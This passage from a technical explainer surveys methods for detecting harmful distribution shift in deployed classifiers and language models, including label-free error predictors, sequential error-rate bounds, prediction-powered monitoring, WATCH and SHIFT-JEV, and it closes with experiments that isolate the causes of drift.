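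Two of the changes the detector found were harmless. The first was in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose training and test images researchers usually treat as samples from one source. The sixes leaned slightly further to the right in the training images than in the test images. The difference was highly statistically significant (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but the classifier still worked well. The second was in a collection of photographs of objects taken from all sides. The new photographs showed the objects from different angles than the old ones, but accuracy did not suffer.

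To judge whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. They then checked the original classifier's answers against the true labels of the images the second classifier was most confident were new. This required true labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But these images may not be typical, so the original classifier's accuracy on them can differ from its overall accuracy.

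They also point out that methods that compress their inputs can miss a change, because many different inputs produce the same compressed value. They thought this was unlikely to matter unless someone caused it on purpose. Their best detector, though, kept a probability for every class, so it could detect changes that entropy misses.

### Assumptions that replace labels

Drift in the outputs can reveal accuracy without new labels if one assumes what kind of change took place. Under label shift, for example, the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" for 90% of cats and 20% of dogs. With equal numbers of both, 55% of its answers are "cat" and its accuracy is 85%. If the share of "cat" answers rises to 69%, label shift implies that 70% of the animals are now cats:

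0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69

If a classifier labels 90% of cats and 80% of dogs correctly, and the share of cats among its images rises from 50% to 70%, "cat" will make up 69% of its answers. Its accuracy will be 87%, so this drift is harmless. "Cat" would also make up 69% of the answers if the share of cats stayed at 50% but a new camera made the classifier label 48% of dogs as cats. Accuracy would then be only 71%. The answers alone cannot show which of these changes happened.

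Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) make a weaker assumption in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict, from the input alone, how large the main model's error will be. Using labelled baseline data, they set a threshold on the predicted error above which most cases actually have large errors. During operation, they track the share of cases above the threshold and raise an alarm when it rises significantly above the baseline rate of large errors.

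The second model doesn't need to be very accurate because it only has to separate large errors from small ones. In tests on four sets of tabular data, Amoukou and colleagues removed most examples of certain groups from the main models' training data and then gradually brought those groups back. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but it flagged between 40% and 90% of the large ones. False alarms almost always made up less than 25% of the cases it flagged, though they sometimes reached 40%.

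The guarantee against false alarms holds only if harmless cases above the threshold do not grow as a share of all cases. If they make up 2% of the baseline and a new group of unusual but easy customers increases their share to 6%, the monitor may raise an alarm even though accuracy has not fallen. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this condition in realistic settings, but checking it on a new stream requires labels. The method also cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because the second model would predict the same errors as before.

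### Monitoring errors with a few labels

Operators who have labels from current traffic don't need to assume a type of change. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. They raise an alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the baseline error rate by more than a set tolerance. The bounds stay valid however often the operator checks them, and the method allows labels to arrive late.

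Averaging over the whole period makes late faults slow to detect. If a model has an error rate of 10% for 900 hours and 30% after that, the running average takes another 300 hours to reach 15%. If the tolerance is five percentage points, an alarm before then would count as false.

Labels are often expensive, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true labels with many from another model. Suppose a judge model marks 20% of 1,000 answers as wrong. On a separate 100 answers that people also check, the judge marks 18% as wrong and people mark 14%. The judge overestimates the error rate by four points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 16%.

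This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, because the human labels measure the judge's bias. A poor judge does make the estimate less precise. If the judge and the human checkers disagree on six of the 100 answers, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the human labels alone. The paper proves a limit on false alarms that holds however good or bad the judge is. However, the human-checked answers must be a random sample of the same traffic. Answers that users complained about don't qualify, because people rarely complain about good answers.

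### WATCH: two alarms instead of one

An error monitor can show that answers have become worse but not why. WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, adds a second monitor that tracks only the inputs. Their example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection.

1. An input monitor compares each new patient with earlier ones and bets that the patients have changed.
2. An error monitor ranks each new prediction error among earlier ones and bets that the errors have changed. It needs the true outcome for every patient.
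3. If the input monitor's stake passes a threshold, WATCH begins to reweight the earlier errors so that the earlier patients resemble the new ones. A small classifier trained to tell old patients from new ones supplies the weights.
4. If the error monitor's stake still passes its own threshold, WATCH raises an alarm.

Both bets work like the ones on image classifiers' entropy. The table shows how WATCH interprets the results, and the last column adds other explanations that would produce the same pattern.

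| Inputs changed? | Error alarm? | Diagnosis | Example | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Mild change in inputs | More young adults, whose risk is easy to predict | Harm still too small to detect |
| Yes | Yes | Extreme change in inputs | Patients much older than those in the training data | Different patients and a new disease strain at the same time |
| No | Yes | Concept shift | A new strain that is especially severe in children | A model update that makes predictions worse |

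Model updates are the most serious complication for anyone monitoring a commercial API. WATCH assumes that the model stays the same. If a provider replaces it with a worse one, errors grow while the patient data look the same, and WATCH reports a concept shift. An operator might then collect new outcome data to retrain a model when the right response was to restore the old version.

Prinster and colleagues tested the diagnosis on medical spending data, simulating one shift of each type 200 times. The average stakes followed the expected patterns, but averages do not show how often a single run would give the right diagnosis. With a mild change in inputs, the standard betting test raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH adapted and raised none. On photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for slight and medium changes in brightness but did raise one at the highest level.

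WATCH also detected concept shifts after fewer observations, averaging between 116 and 190 on three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for the error-rate test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. This may be partly because WATCH responds to any change in the errors that reweighting does not explain, while the error-rate test responds only if a particular kind of error becomes more frequent.

A later revision of the paper corrected one of its theorems to state that the guarantee also requires that each new observation does not depend on the order of the earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues say this does not affect their experiments. The condition may fail in a hospital where a series of infected patients makes the next infection more likely.

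### SHIFT-JEV: more signals

WATCH needs true outcomes, but a monitor can also combine several signals that need no labels. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, do this for language models that choose from a list of options, for example to decide which department should handle a customer's message. Their system uses four kinds of signal:

- uncertainty, which includes entropy, the highest option probability and its lead over the second highest
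- format, measured by how much probability the model gives to valid options rather than other text
- consistency, measured by whether the choice changes when the options appear in a different order
- input distance, measured by how far the meaning of a message is from that of normal messages.

The first three are inputs to a score that predicts whether an answer is wrong. Saeed and colleagues left out input distance because unfamiliar messages were not reliably harder. Input distance alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller of their two main models and 0.50, which is chance, for the larger. A score that included it exceeded its error limits more often.

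They then tested which signals detect which changes. Each simulated stream had 200 normal messages followed by 200 changed ones. The changes were new subjects, requests that often fit none of the options, a different mix of correct answers, and altered lists of options. The table gives the percentage of streams in which each detector raised an alarm, first for Qwen3-0.6B and then for Qwen3-4B.

| Detector | New subjects | Requests outside the options | Different mix of answers | Altered options | False alarms |
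|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on entropy | 33 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| CUSUM on highest probability | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 8 | 2 / 5 |
| CUSUM on input distance | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| CUSUM on combined error score | 99 / 97 | 100 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 36 / 20 | 7 / 3 |
| Counts of chosen options | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 70 / 64 | 6 / 10 |

Entropy did very badly. One possible reason is that Saeed and colleagues normalised it, which usually means dividing by the maximum for the number of options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Its normalised entropy is 0.68. With 77 options, as in one of the new subjects, the model might give one option 0.5 and four others 0.125 each. The highest probability is now lower, but normalised entropy has also fallen, to 0.32. A CUSUM set to detect rises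 in entropy would miss this change.

The shift in the mix of answers left every confidence signal unchanged, because each message still looked normal and the model's confidence in its answers stayed the same. Only the counts of chosen options revealed the shift, after about 36 messages. It did not appear to reduce accuracy, although Saeed and colleagues compared one fairly easy task with the average of four.

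Combining the signals improves detection, but Saeed and colleagues do not test whether it identifies causes. Their table suggests it could do so only roughly. An alarm from the counts but not from input distance would probably mean that either the mix of answers or the options had changed, but it would not show which. New subjects and requests outside the options both trigger nearly every detector. All the simulated changes were in the messages or the options, so the results don't cover model updates, temperature changes or server faults.

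Another test shows that the signals reveal little about harm. Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong. The full system declined to answer only about 40% of these messages and answered the rest incorrectly. Input distance could not help because the messages themselves were normal.

An alarm can still be useful before anyone knows its cause. After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV answers only when its error score is especially low. On one set of knowledge questions, this reduced the share of streams with more than 10% wrong answers from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On another task, it raised the smaller model's share from 20% to 38%.

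### Experiments that separate the causes

Changing one thing at a time narrows down the cause of drift better than watching more signals. Replaying fixed prompts rules out changes in traffic. Running the old and new models on those prompts, with the same settings and servers, then isolates the effect of the model update.

Testing one change at a time can miss causes that act together. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 saved prompts with every combination of old and new model and old and new settings:

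| | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.40 nats | 0.45 nats |
| New model | 0.45 nats | 0.60 nats |

The model update alone raises entropy by 0.05 nats, and so does the settings change alone. The other 0.10 nats appear only when both change, for example because the new model responds differently to the new system prompt. Restoring either the old model or the old settings would remove 0.15 of the 0.20 nats.

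The four runs should happen at the same time on randomly chosen servers, so that differences in load or hardware are not mistaken for effects of the model. Usually only the provider can arrange this. API customers can replay prompts and control the settings they send, but they often cannot choose a server or run a version the provider has withdrawn. They also may not see a change to hidden instructions.

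None of these comparisons shows whether the answers have become worse, so an operator also needs to label a random sample of answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% at the 5% significance level, the operator needs about 680 labelled answers from each period. Grading the old and new models' answers to the same questions usually requires fewer labels, because differences in question difficulty cancel out.

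The table lists what each check can rule out. A check that finds a difference does not exclude additional causes.

| Check | If there is a difference | If there is no difference | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay fixed prompts | Traffic is not the only cause | The model, settings and software probably have not changed for these prompts | Faults that affect only other requests |
| Compare averages by type of prompt | A change in the shares of these types is not the only cause | A change in the shares is the likelier cause | Changes in the mix within a type, or changes that cancel |
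| Run old and new versions on the same inputs | The update changes the outputs | The update is not the cause for these inputs | Effects that appear only with other settings |
| Rerun with the old settings | The settings contribute to the drift | The settings alone are not the cause | Settings that the provider changes without telling customers |
| Group the same requests by server | A change that affects all servers equally is not the only cause | A fault on only some servers is unlikely | Faults that affect every server |
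| Label random samples from before and after | Accuracy has changed, for whatever reason | A large change in accuracy is unlikely | Small changes, and harm to a small group of users |
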